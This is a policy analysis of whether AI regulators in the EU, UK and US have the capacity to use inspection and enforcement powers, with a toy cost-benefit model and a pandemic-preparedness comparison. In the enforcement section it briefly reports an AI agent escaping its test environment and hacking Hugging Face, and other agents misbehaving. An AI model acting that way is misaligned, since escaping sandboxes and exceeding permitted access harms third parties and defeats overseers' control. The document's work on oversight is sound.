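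Pour Demain, a think tank, has called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph reports. The office would need a net gain of roughly thirty staff every year to reach that number. Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups wrote to the Commission in May that the office's resourcing "does not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". The amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as it stood that month, would add to those tasks by putting the office in sole charge of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model.

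*Regulating AI Agents*, by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), gives another reason to expect a shortage. The Act assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is on the market. That assumption does not hold for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and occasional checks are a poor way to oversee them. Continuous oversight takes deep expertise and costly investment, which Gardhouse and her colleagues think governments currently struggle to provide.

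Mätzler notes that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. Tips from insiders let a small office decide where to look without much staff time, though someone still has to follow them up.

Nobody outside the European Commission had to confirm that its AI Office was ready. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that the office "established the structures and competencies needed" before August, but this is the Commission's own account, and it gives no test that the office passed. The office still had a useful year to prepare between the start of the companies' duties and the start of enforcement. During that year, developers had to notify the Commission when they were building one of the most advanced models, and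 the office held technical discussions with them about how they assessed risks.

Despite those discussions, the office and its outside evaluators struggled in the months before August to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web. Anthropic did offer Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission. Virkkunen told Parliament that from August, access would be mandatory where necessary. This difficulty is evidence against making an agency wait for its powers, because the office needed developers' permission to practise on the models it most had to understand.

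### The first four months of enforcement

On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had sent its first formal requests for information to more than thirty companies. According to TIC's en la Web, one group of questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models. The other concerned copyright and transparency, and went mainly to companies that had not joined the office's voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data.

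The office soon had more specific incidents to ask about. In July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that the EU had "learned of it from a corporate blog". On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict or even recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly linked a possible recall to particular incidents before.

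The EU AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies more questions, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission still wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

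Publicly known enforcement has not gone beyond requests for information under Article 91. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, with several researchers and members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market removal. The signatories also wanted the EU to be able to verify companies' declarations about compute use and test results, since the most demanding obligations depend on those declarations.

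A slow start may have little to do with staffing. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph notes that the team behind those cases was larger and drew on years of experience in competition law. The Commission calls its technical discussions with companies "a first tool of choice", so it would probably have begun with questions even if it had 160 people. A better sign of its capacity will be whether it opens an evaluation when a company gives incomplete answers.

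### Britain's institute

AISI has the money and technical reputation that the AI Office lacks, but it has no statutory powers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the American centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. AISI may also get more from the government's latest Budget, which put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That source does not give AISI's share.

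AISI gets models by asking developers for them. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in July that AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind before release. This kind of access lets the institute measure trends that no single developer would see. Narayan's September update to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), cited AISI's finding that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well above that trend. The update also included AISI among the organisations whose own agents had misbehaved that summer.

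The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined this arrangement in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The committee called AISI's work invaluable but pointed out that AISI "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

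The committee identified ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety and made recommendations on each. The second gap on its list is the lack of statutory powers for model access, and later ones include the lack of independent verification, mandatory incident reports and a power to halt deployment. The committee wanted legislation and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. The government, accountable to Parliament, would still decide which risks are acceptable, and AISI could supply evidence for those decisions without having to make them.

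A law on access would have limited reach. The committee notes that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. The government could penalise their business in Britain, but a company might respond by releasing its models there later than elsewhere.

It is also not settled who would hold the power. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body with enforcement powers, covering the whole AI supply chain. A new body would need time to hire people who can test models, or would have to borrow them from AISI. Parliament could then give the power to an agency that is not ready to use it, while the country's best testers remain at AISI, which has no powers.

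### The government's answer so far

The government has not committed to compulsory testing. Before the report appeared, Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The government normally has two months to reply formally to a select committee, so its reply is due in mid-January 2027.

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement on four guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risk. He added that the experts might work inside the companies, in an exchange that Byrne (2026) published the same day in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Byrne asked whether the developers would accept this, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that he had talked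 to them and that even they were becoming worried. He offered companies AISI's help with evaluation but did not say he would make them accept it.

The occasion also showed how much influence an institute can have without powers. AISI had written to Burnham the day before that AI "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it stressed its uncertainty. It also warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee and had it published that afternoon, but a prime minister who disliked the message could have kept it private.

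### The American order

Executive Order 14409 gives the central role in American testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), whose staff include experts in breaking into computers. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. If the standard is poor, nobody outside the agency can tell. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision.

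The NSA's tests also cover only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens could fall outside the order.

After the government, covered models go next to "trusted partners", which include companies that run critical infrastructure. Liu notes that the order contains no public criteria for choosing them. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House finalised a framework for the voluntary tests in August but had not released it by 10 September. It is easier to justify keeping the test questions secret than the procedure. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes a government's claim to first access from access for independent evaluators, who provide assurance about a model's safety. The order mainly concerns government access.

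The US government can forcefully stop an AI model, but it has only a weak, voluntary way to find out whether it should. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government caused two of the country's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June. These were presumably the two Anthropic models on which the Commerce Department had just placed export controls.

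### The centre now called CAISSI

The Commerce Department's civilian testing centre, first called the AI Safety Institute and then CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. The centre's budget of $10 million a year would pay for forty specialists at $250,000 each, including salary and overheads, but leave nothing for computers. The export-control bureau described earlier has a budget more than twenty times as large.

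The centre's leadership has been less stable than its funding. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has also served as the centre's acting director since then. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

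Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could raise the centre's profile and perhaps its budget. Both could happen, but a larger budget would not make up for lost independence if the centre's findings never became public. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

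Since the order on frontier models is voluntary and a later president can revoke it, several members of Congress want to put federal testing into law. The House science committee unanimously approved a bill in June that would make the centre permanent, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also proposed removing a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire, then withdrew that proposal too. Making the centre permanent would help it keep staff, but it would still be short of money and people.

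Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner went further in September. Their bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).

Congress cannot easily make an American agency independent through funding or legislation. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, favours a commission of about five members whom the president could not dismiss at will, but he thinks Congress probably lacks the power to create one after the Supreme Court's recent rulings. The president could instead publicly promise to respect the members' tenure, though no court would enforce this. If an American capacity condition required a director who could not be dismissed at will, the agency might never be able to meet it. Congress would do better to require safeguards it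 can still provide, such as a duty to publish findings by a deadline.

### Comparing the agencies

AISI's experience weakens the claim that an agency without powers never becomes ready. It built its expertise through voluntary access, with generous funding and cooperative developers. The AI Office also asked for access but did not always get it. A legislature that makes an agency wait for compulsory powers therefore relies on developers to help train their future inspector, and they can stop helping if they dislike its findings.

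An agency can also lose capacity quickly, as CAISSI did. A readiness finding from March 2026 would have been badly out of date by the autumn, because two directors had left and publication had stopped. A capacity condition therefore needs repeat checks, and some events, such as a director's departure, should probably trigger one automatically.

The table shows the agencies' powers and capacity in early December 2026. The European staff figures date from before August, and the British budget figure is an estimate from the Associated Press comparison.

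| Agency | Powers over frontier models | Staff and budget | Independence | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and access, require changes or a recall, and fine companies up to 3% of turnover | 36 to just over 40 in the unit for advanced models, more than 140 in all | Part of the Commission, with an independent Scientific Panel that can raise alerts | AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 and 101 |
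| UK AI Security Institute | None; developers give access voluntarily | About $80 million a year | Part of government, with no statutory protection | No statute; a Commons committee wants a law on model access |
| US National Security Agency | Decides which models the order covers; developers give access voluntarily for up to 30 days | Classified | Sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check | Executive Order 14409, which a president can revoke |
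| US testing centre (CAISSI) | None; developers cooperate voluntarily | $10 million a year | Acting director; staff reportedly answer informally to the White House | No statute of its own; a House committee has approved a bill |

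## When waiting for capacity is worth its cost

The problems a mediocre agency catches with a power can still outweigh the trouble the agency causes. How competent the agency must be depends on the power. The simple model below shows why. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and it does not come from a published study.

### How much capacity is enough

Take the power to hold a copy of a frontier model's weights. Its value over a year is

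*V* = *q·h·A* − *b·D* − *w*

Here *h* is the chance that a serious problem arises during the year, *A* is the harm that dealing with it would avert, and *q* is the chance that the agency catches the problem and handles it. On the cost side, *b* is the chance that the weights leak through the agency, *D* is the damage a leak would do, and *w* is the cost of wrongful interventions, such as holding up a harmless model. The power is worth having when *V* is above zero, which means

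*q* > (*b·D* + *w*) / (*h·A*)

Suppose a serious problem has a 5% chance of arising each year, and dealing with it would avert $100 billion of harm. Then *h·A* is $5 billion. If the agency has a 5% chance of leaking the weights and a leak would do $40 billion of damage, *b·D* is $2 billion. If wrongful interventions cost another $1 billion, the threshold is (2 + 1) / 5, or 0.6, so the agency should hold the copy only if it would handle at least 60% of serious problems.

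If inspectors instead examine the same model on the developer's premises, and this cuts the chance of a leak to 0.5%, *b·D* falls to 0.2 and the threshold to 0.24. An agency with a *q* of 0.4 is therefore ready to inspect at the developer's office but not to hold a copy. Holding a copy would have to raise *q* by 0.36 to make up for the extra leak risk, which is a large gain to expect from private testing and more time with the model.

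The value of *q* depends on institutional as well as technical capacity. An agency that detects 80% of problems but gets only half its findings acted on has a *q* of 0.4. Hiring more researchers would raise that figure only a little, while a legal power to demand corrections might double it. Britain's AISI is plausibly in this position. Poor testing lowers *q* and also raises *w*, because staff who miss dangerous models tend to condemn harmless ones too.

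Nobody knows *h*, *A* or *D* for frontier AI, even roughly. With the same costs, the threshold for holding a copy would be 0.15 if *h·A* were 20 but 1.5 if it were 2, in which case even a perfect agency should not have the power. Two people who agree about how good an agency is can therefore disagree about whether it is ready if they disagree about how dangerous the models are.

### What a year of waiting costs

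Suppose the agency starts with a *q* of 0.4 and the legislature is deciding whether to let it hold copies. The power would lose 1 a year (5 × 0.4 − 3), but would gain 1 a year if *q* rose to 0.8. The table shows four cases over three years, assuming that any improvement comes after the first year.

| Case | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant now, and use raises *q* to 0.8 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
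| Grant now, and *q* stays at 0.4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Wait, and *q* rises to 0.8 anyway | 0 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Wait, and *q* stays at 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If using the power is certain to make the agency competent, waiting is the better bet only when capacity has more than a 50% chance of growing without it. Over ten years, that chance would have to exceed 89%, because an early grant would be worth 8 and a successful wait 9. The required chance is higher over a long period because one bad year matters less and more is lost if the wait never ends.

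Of course, the agency may learn nothing from using the power. Let *u* be the chance that use makes it competent and *g* the chance that it becomes competent while waiting. If the legislature takes the power back after a failed first year, granting now is better when

(*u* − *g*) × later gains > first-year loss

In the three-year example, the first-year loss is 1 and the later gains are 2, so granting the power now is better than waiting only if the agency's probability of learning with the power (*u*) exceeds its probability of learning without it (*g*) by more than 0.5. The legislature must also be able to withdraw the power, because otherwise the loss from a failed experiment is 3 instead of 1.

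### Whether officials learn without power

In *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), the political scientists Gailmard and Patty model this question as a game over two periods between a legislature and an official. The legislature decides how much discretion to give the official, meaning how wide a range of policies the official may choose from. The official decides whether to make the effort to become an expert, and later whether to stay or leave for a better-paid job. "Slackers" care only about pay, so they never invest in expertise and leave after the first period. "Zealots" care about policy and will invest if they expect to have enough influence for long enough.

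A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Becoming an expert costs an official 3. Each year of using that expertise on decisions that matter is worth 2 to her, and staying for a second year costs her 0.5 in lost pay. If she has full discretion from the start and a chance *p* of keeping her job, she expects 2 + 1.5*p*, which exceeds 3 only if *p* is above two-thirds. If the legislature withholds all discretion for the first year, she can expect at most 1.5 and will not invest. If it grants discretion worth 1 to her in the first year and 3 in the second, she expects 1 + 2.5*p* and will invest if *p* is above 0.8. So a promise of more power later can persuade her to invest, but only if her job is more secure than it would need to be with full discretion from the start.

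Gailmard and Patty's solution also grants discretion in stages. The legislature gives none to officials it expects to remain ignorant. If it thinks they may become experts, it generally starts with an intermediate amount and gives at least as much once they are experts. Starting below that level does not help, and they note that it may drive the zealots out sooner. A capacity condition that leaves an agency with nothing to do until it passes a test would run into this problem.

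How far the result applies to AI depends on the skill. Gailmard and Patty write about expertise that loses at least some of its value when an official leaves government. People who can test models can sell that skill to any AI company, so they have a reason to learn it whether or not an agency has powers. They have much less reason to learn how to write an order that will survive an appeal, or how to decide whether a doubtful finding justifies delaying a release. This suggests that technical capacity can grow without power, as it did at AISI, while parts of institutional capacity probably cannot.

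People with portable skills are also hard to keep. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) modelled pay and promotion in public agencies and found that the policies needed to retain motivated experts depend greatly on whether the private sector values their expertise. In Gailmard and Patty's model, nobody becomes an expert if government pay is too far below outside offers or if jobs are too insecure. The American testing centre has both problems, and one of its directors lasted only days. Giving the centre legal powers without improving pay and job security would probably do very little to build its expertise.

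An expert agency may also have strong opinions. In the model only zealots become experts, so a legislature that wants a competent agency has to accept one with an agenda. An AI agency might attract people who fear the technology or want their country to lead in it. Better staff would then raise *q* without necessarily lowering *w*, which is a reason to keep appeals and outside review even when an agency is very good.

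Effort can be rewarded without formal powers, though. In Sisak and Swank's (2026) model, politicians' trust and officials' effort reinforce each other. When politicians act on proposals they cannot judge for themselves, officials work hard on them and the proposals deserve the trust, but officials stop trying when politicians reject them. Responses like Andy Burnham's decision to publish AISI's letter could sustain that trust and effort without any statute.

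### Why legal limits are weaker at a weak agency

A legislature may not be able to avoid this dilemma by granting a power now and writing strict limits into the law. *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform* (Huber and McCarty, 2004) finds that low capacity weakens officials' incentive to comply with legislation.

Their companion chapter, *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, sets out the mechanism. An official attempts an action, and the outcome differs from it by a random error, which can be larger when capacity is lower. Politicians see only the outcome, so they may punish an official who tried to obey and missed, and spare one who disobeyed and got lucky. The larger the errors can be, the less an official reduces his risk of punishment by trying to comply. When the expected penalty is fairly small, the furthest a law can move an official's action from what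 he would have done without it is proportional to that penalty and inversely proportional to the largest possible error.

A law might let an AI agency delay a release only if the model would substantially help an attacker. If the agency's test results vary wildly from week to week, it will break that rule by accident, however conscientious its staff. The rule still has some value because a company can take the agency to court, but it protects companies least when the agency is least capable.

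Huber and McCarty also conclude that politicians have little incentive to reform a low-capacity bureaucracy, so it is risky to assume that capacity will grow while everyone waits. Their model best fits governments where senior officials cannot control their subordinates or where corruption is common. But much of the error in AI testing comes from immature science, which affects well-run agencies too. Politicians may be more willing to fund better testing methods than the model implies if they see those methods improve results.

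### Loading an agency too early

Researchers who study government in poor countries warn against "premature load bearing", which means giving an organisation tasks it cannot yet perform. The organisation does them badly, and the strain can destroy some of the capability it already had.

Customs records from Kenya and Pakistan show that as official tariffs rose, officials collected a larger share of import value, until the tariff reached about 60%. Above that rate, the share stopped rising. In a comparison of 63 countries, firms reported waiting an average of 58 days for a construction permit where following the law would have taken fewer than 200 days, but only 47 days where it would have taken more than 300. One explanation is that when officials cannot enforce a rule, they and the firms replace it with private deals.

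The same could happen to an AI agency. If the law requires it to test every new version of every frontier model but it has staff for only a quarter of them, it has to waive the tests for the rest. The waivers will tend to go to companies it knows and gets on with. Five years later, it may have plenty of staff and still settle matters by telephone, because everyone involved learned to work that way.

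The same research offers little support for building capacity first and granting powers later. An organisation that does not have to produce results can survive by looking capable. In Solomon Islands, foreign assistance paid for a modern courthouse that judges used twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. Outsiders could find it just as hard to judge a testing institute that has a secure building and a published methodology but no power to inspect anyone. These researchers think organisations become capable by attempting real tasks and failing at some of them. They object to giving an organisation too much to do at first, so their work supports starting with small powers more than it supports waiting.

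### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. They reason that if AI may bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted is worth paying for. They worry that heavy regulation would hold back innovation. They point to the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed, and to nuclear safety rules that made clean power too expensive. Laws are also hard to undo, so *w* in the model may be a loss that recurs for decades.

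Those examples count mainly against rules on what companies may build or sell. A power to inspect can be a nuisance, but it doesn't make a technology too expensive to sell. Winter and Bullock accept this and would start reporting duties now. They estimate that a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. When the government consulted on the rule, the companies did not object to the basic idea, though some asked for changes to the frequency and for careful handling of what they sent. Winter and Bullock would then add audits by the government or independent bodies. Building capacity first therefore includes granting powers in stages, beginning with the least burdensome.

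The plan depends on governments funding capacity before they need it. Winter and Bullock report that both the EU and the United States struggle to hire qualified people, partly because private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. They suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency. That would help with a sudden technical question, but between emergencies the reservists would learn little about running an inspectorate.

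The plan also needs legislators to act again later. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They use the figure to argue against blocking state AI laws before a federal law exists, but Congress's low output is equally a problem for anyone who would leave inspection powers to a future statute. With a capacity condition, Congress could pass one law now, and later powers would need only a readiness finding or a default date to take effect.

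Winter and Bullock's answer to the worry that a regulator will look for reasons to use its powers is oversight by elected politicians. This deals better with an overzealous agency than with a neglected one, because politicians who can restrain an agency can also underfund it. The American testing centre's budget suggests that neglect is at least as likely as overzealousness.

### Granting powers now

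ControlAI, a British campaign group that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, has proposed much faster action. Its earlier brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposed making AISI a statutory regulator that licenses frontier developers, large computing facilities and applications built on licensed models. A new AI Security Board could order a model to be shut down. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters* (2025) argues for choosing AISI, which already has the technical expertise. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, reports that speakers at an event in Parliament in September called for licensing and a statutory footing for AISI.

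Much of a licensing authority's work would fall outside AISI's expertise. Under the brief, any facility above 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about a hundred modern AI chips, would need a compute licence. AISI would have to process applications from universities, hospitals and small cloud companies, check their customer records and defend its refusals in court. Its best researchers might well leave. Starting with only the training licence, set at 10²⁵ operations, would give AISI much less work at first, because that licence would cover far fewer organisations. It would also use more of what AISI is good at.

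ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make developing superintelligence a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and would give the monitoring powers to the Secretary of State instead of a regulator. Designated compute providers would have to record who their customers are, how much compute each one gets and, as far as they know, what it is for. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September 2026 as a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

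Enforcing the bill's ban would take technical expertise, even though a ban, unlike a licence, doesn't require anyone to decide how much risk is acceptable. This is because the bill also covers systems that are on the way to superintelligence. Their developers would have to take precautions against "material" improvements in skills such as hacking and manipulation, and an improvement is material if someone with relevant expertise would consider it meaningful. Prosecutors and ministers would both need such experts. Before prescribing any precautions, the Secretary of State would have to give Parliament a statement of the threats they address and the evidence that they are adequate and no stricter than necessary, and then review it at least every six months. A department without technical staff could not write that statement honestly, so the requirement works as a modest capacity condition,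 although ministers would judge their own readiness.

ControlAI worked with Sobel on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes it as a last-resort power for the Secretary of State to order data centres to shut down in an emergency. Using this power wrongly could do enormous harm, since hospitals and banks may depend on the same data centres. Yet a government that waited for an emergency before seeking the legal authority would be too late. The power is therefore a good candidate for granting from the start, with preparation focused on deciding when to use it.

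ControlAI's position stems from its estimate of the danger and owes little to optimism about agencies. A guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, likewise argues that AISI's research and voluntary tests cannot protect Britain from a superintelligent system, and that Britain should ban the development of such systems at home and then seek an international ban. If *h·A* in the model were 100 instead of 5, the threshold for holding a copy would fall from 0.6 to 0.03, and almost any agency would qualify.

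However, that calculation is unrealistic because it leaves the damage from a leak unchanged, and a model dangerous enough to multiply *h·A* by twenty would also be far more dangerous in a thief's hands. If *b·D* also rises twentyfold, to 40, the threshold for holding a copy is 0.41. For inspection on the developer's premises, where *b·D* rises only to 4, the threshold is 0.05. Belief in extreme risk is therefore a strong argument for letting a weak agency inspect models on the developer's premises, but a much weaker one for letting it take copies.

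### Starting a new agency

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) propose that Congress create a new expert agency. They compare American technology policy to software that programmers keep patching because nobody has time to rebuild it. Their example is June's export controls on Anthropic's models. Officials imposed the controls under a law written for another purpose and lifted them after informal negotiations. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release.

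This undermines the assumption in the table above that a year of waiting does no harm. A government that has not given an agency proper powers may still intervene, with less evidence and no procedure. Suppose that this improvisation subtracts 0.5 for every year without a functioning power. Waiting is then worth 1.5 over three years if capacity grows and −1.5 if it does not, compared with 1 for granting the power now. Capacity would need an 83% chance of growing on its own to make waiting the better choice, up from 50%. A capable agency might not stop a president from improvising, but it would make it harder to claim that there was no alternative.

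Ramzanali and Lenhart reject leaving AI regulation to an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed such a body this summer, and several other technology executives praised the idea. FINRA enforces federal law under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that it works only because of that backing. Congress would therefore still have to build public capacity, because someone in government would need to know enough to overrule the private body.

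Their own proposal has a different capacity problem. The new agency would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection, and prepare for future technologies. This broad remit may make it harder for a few AI companies to capture the agency, but it also means hiring lawyers, economists and model testers all at once, starting with no staff. If Congress gives the agency every power on the first day, it will be a clear example of premature load bearing. The agency could instead absorb the existing testing centre and begin with frontier models, adding its other duties as it hires.

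### What fast progress changes

Advocates of early powers say that AI is progressing too fast to wait, while their opponents say that it is progressing so fast that any rule written today will soon be wrong. The model partly supports both views. Suppose that every gain and loss doubles each year. If the agency learns from using the power, granting it now yields −1, +2 and +4, a total of 5. A successful wait yields 6, and an unsuccessful one yields nothing. To be the better bet, waiting again needs an 83% chance of success. Early mistakes do less harm than later ones, so a government that must learn by making mistakes has reason to start soon.

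If the agency does not learn, the same power causes losses of 1, then 2, then 4. Fast progress increases the losses from both delay and failure, and the ability to withdraw a power matters more than in a slow-moving field.

It can also reduce the capacity an agency already has. Caputo also pointed out in early 2025 that the EU's rules refer to "models", although systems and agents built from them may become a larger source of danger. An inspectorate trained on last year's methods has the same weakness. If its *q* slips from 0.8 to 0.5 while the threshold stays at 0.6, the power to hold copies loses value every year, even though the staff are as good as before at the job they were hired to do.

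## Testing capacity: what pandemic preparedness scores did and did not predict

The model in the last section depends on *q*, the chance that an agency catches a serious problem and handles it. Nobody can look that number up, so before making a readiness finding, someone has to test the agency and judge from the result how it would handle a real case. In the years before COVID-19, public health experts tried to do this for whole countries by scoring almost every government on its readiness for an epidemic. The pandemic began within months of the best-known ranking.

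### Two ways to score a country

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, developed the *Global Health Security Index* (2019), or GHS Index, with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Researchers from the Economist's analysis arm use public documents to answer a fixed list of questions about each of 195 countries, such as whether it has a national plan for epidemics. A country therefore loses points if it has a capability but publishes nothing about it.

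According to the GHS Index's *Methodology*, the 2021 edition has 171 questions in six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", meaning the political and social conditions that make a country vulnerable. Each category has a score out of 100 and counts equally towards the total.

The World Health Organization (WHO) sets out the procedure for its voluntary Joint External Evaluation (JEE) in *Joint external evaluation tool* (2022). A government first scores its own capacity in 19 areas, from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). A team of foreign experts then reviews the evidence, visits sites and settles the final scores in discussion with the country's own experts. To reach a higher level on any indicator, a country must meet every requirement of the level below, so it cannot make up for a missing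 safeguard with a strength elsewhere. But the foreign experts need the agreement of the officials they are assessing, which probably makes harsh scores rare.

Countries' scores on the GHS Index and the JEE mostly agree. Haider and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness*, found a correlation of 0.82 between them, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The GHS Index's researchers drew on published JEE reports, so this correlation is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate than it would be if the two measures were independent.

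### The first months of COVID-19

The 2019 index ranked the United States first, with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom second, with 77.9. The average score was about 40.

*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared those scores with how 36 mostly rich countries were doing on 15 May 2020. It ranked each country on cases per million, deaths per million, recoveries and tests, and averaged the four ranks. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. The Netherlands, third in the index, came last, and New Zealand, 35th in the index, came first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.41, so the countries experts had rated better prepared tended to do worse.

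The data have problems, however. They give New Zealand a recovery rate of 124%. They also put Britain, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain below 0.5%, presumably because those governments were not reporting recoveries, so all four fell to the bottom of that ranking.

The correlation between preparedness scores and death rates also depended on when it was measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the two in the larger EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic the correlation was +0.52, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates. By the end of 2020 it had vanished, and by July 2021 it was −0.55.

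### Counting the dead

Well-prepared countries also count deaths more completely. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, divided the COVID-19 deaths each country reported by an estimate of the true number. High-income countries had reported about 75% of their deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. If a country in each group lost 1,000 people per million, the high-income country would report about 750 of those deaths and the sub-Saharan country about 90, so the better-prepared country's death rate would appear about eight times as high.

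A good AI agency would have the same problem. If it finds more of the dangerous faults in models than its predecessor did, a legislature that judges it by the number of known faults will think the agency is failing.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both undercounting and age in 183 countries. For the years 2020 and 2021 they used excess deaths, the number of deaths above what a country would expect in normal times. The estimates came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle. They then calculated, for each country,

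ratio = excess deaths / Σ (US COVID-19 death rate at age *i* × population at age *i*)

The ratio divides the number of people who died in a country by the number who would have died if each age group had the American death rate. A country with a ratio of 2 had twice as many deaths as it would have had at American rates.

The correlation between index scores and excess death rates was +0.11 before the age correction, too small to distinguish from zero, and −0.39 after it. After adjusting for income, each additional five points on the index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

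The correlation of −0.39 between preparedness scores and death rates accounts for only about 15% of the variation between countries. The GHS Index website therefore overstated the result when it reported that the "vast majority" of well-prepared countries had lower death rates than less prepared ones. The United States, still top of the index, had only the 41st-lowest mortality ratio among 57 high-income countries.

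### Why the studies disagree

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), a *Lancet* study of 177 countries up to September 2021, had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. It adjusted the share of people infected and the share of infected people who died for factors such as age, season, altitude and income, and found that neither the GHS Index nor the JEE was associated with either outcome.

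Trust was associated with lower infection rates. If the associations are causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented 12.9% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented 40.3%. These effects are large, but about 61% of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

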